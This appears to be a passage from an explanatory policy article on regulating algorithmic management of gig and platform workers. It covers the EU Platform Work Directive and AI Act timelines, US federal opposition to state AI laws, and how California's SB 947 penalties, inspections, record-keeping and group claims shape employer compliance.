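A directive binds governments, so a courier in Lyon generally can't use it against a private platform until France passes a law to implement it. She might be able to sue the French state for her lost pay, but that would be slow. The European Commission has asked states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). It can also take them to court. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. The fine came more than three years after the deadline.

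In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management in every workplace. The Commission plans to include a chapter on it in a Quality Jobs Act, and in July 2026 it opened a second round of consultation with employers and unions. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it. The Platform Work Directive took almost five years from proposal to deadline, and at that pace the picker in Turin would get similar rights in late 2031. The AI Act's duties for employment systems would have applied sooner, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

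The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law that would. SB 947 may also be harder to challenge than other AI laws, because states have long had the power to set minimum labour standards for both union and non-union employers.

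### What makes employers comply

SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager's time costs $60 an hour, an employer that cared only about that penalty would save money by skipping a review unless it was fairly likely to be caught.

| Review | Cost | Chance of getting caught that makes skipping it pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour with the system's own data | $30 | 6% |
| Two hours with the personnel file and some calls | $120 | 24% |
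| A full day with witness interviews | $480 | 96% |

The penalty therefore encourages the quickest review that might satisfy the law. If the state caught one violation in 50, it would need a penalty of $6,000 to make a two-hour review worthwhile. These figures understate the incentive because they leave out the statute's other remedies. By comparison, the AI Act will allow fines for breaching most duties on high-risk systems. For a large company, the maximum will be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

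Large penalties do little if nobody finds the violations. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, but employers decide whether the law covers their software. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers the following year, they found audits from 18. The city agency later reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. SB 947 could have a similar problem. An employer that skips the review will probably also skip the notice, so the employee may never learn that software was involved. The Roosevelt Institute proposes a public register of every automated management tool an employer uses, which would at least give inspectors a list to start from.

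Inspectors also need to be able to test what they find. An inspector trained to check ladders and payslips may not know how to rerun a score with one record changed. A small specialist team could do this for a whole state if the records still exist. The AI Act will require employers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That is far too short for a case like the Dutch regulator's against Uber, which took six years. California's anti-discrimination regulations are better on this point because they require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

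By shifting the burden of proof, SB 947 reduces the need for expert inspectors, but only once someone has shown that the employer used a system.

Group claims help when each worker's loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A courier who lost €1,040 over six months because of a faulty ranking would probably not sue alone, but 5,000 couriers with the same loss together have a claim worth €5.2 million. European unions and other organisations can increasingly bring such cases. Many American employers require staff to settle disputes individually in private arbitration, which the Supreme Court allowed in 2018. Those agreements don't bind public prosecutors or California's Labor Commissioner, so many employees will depend on these offices to bring cases under SB 947.
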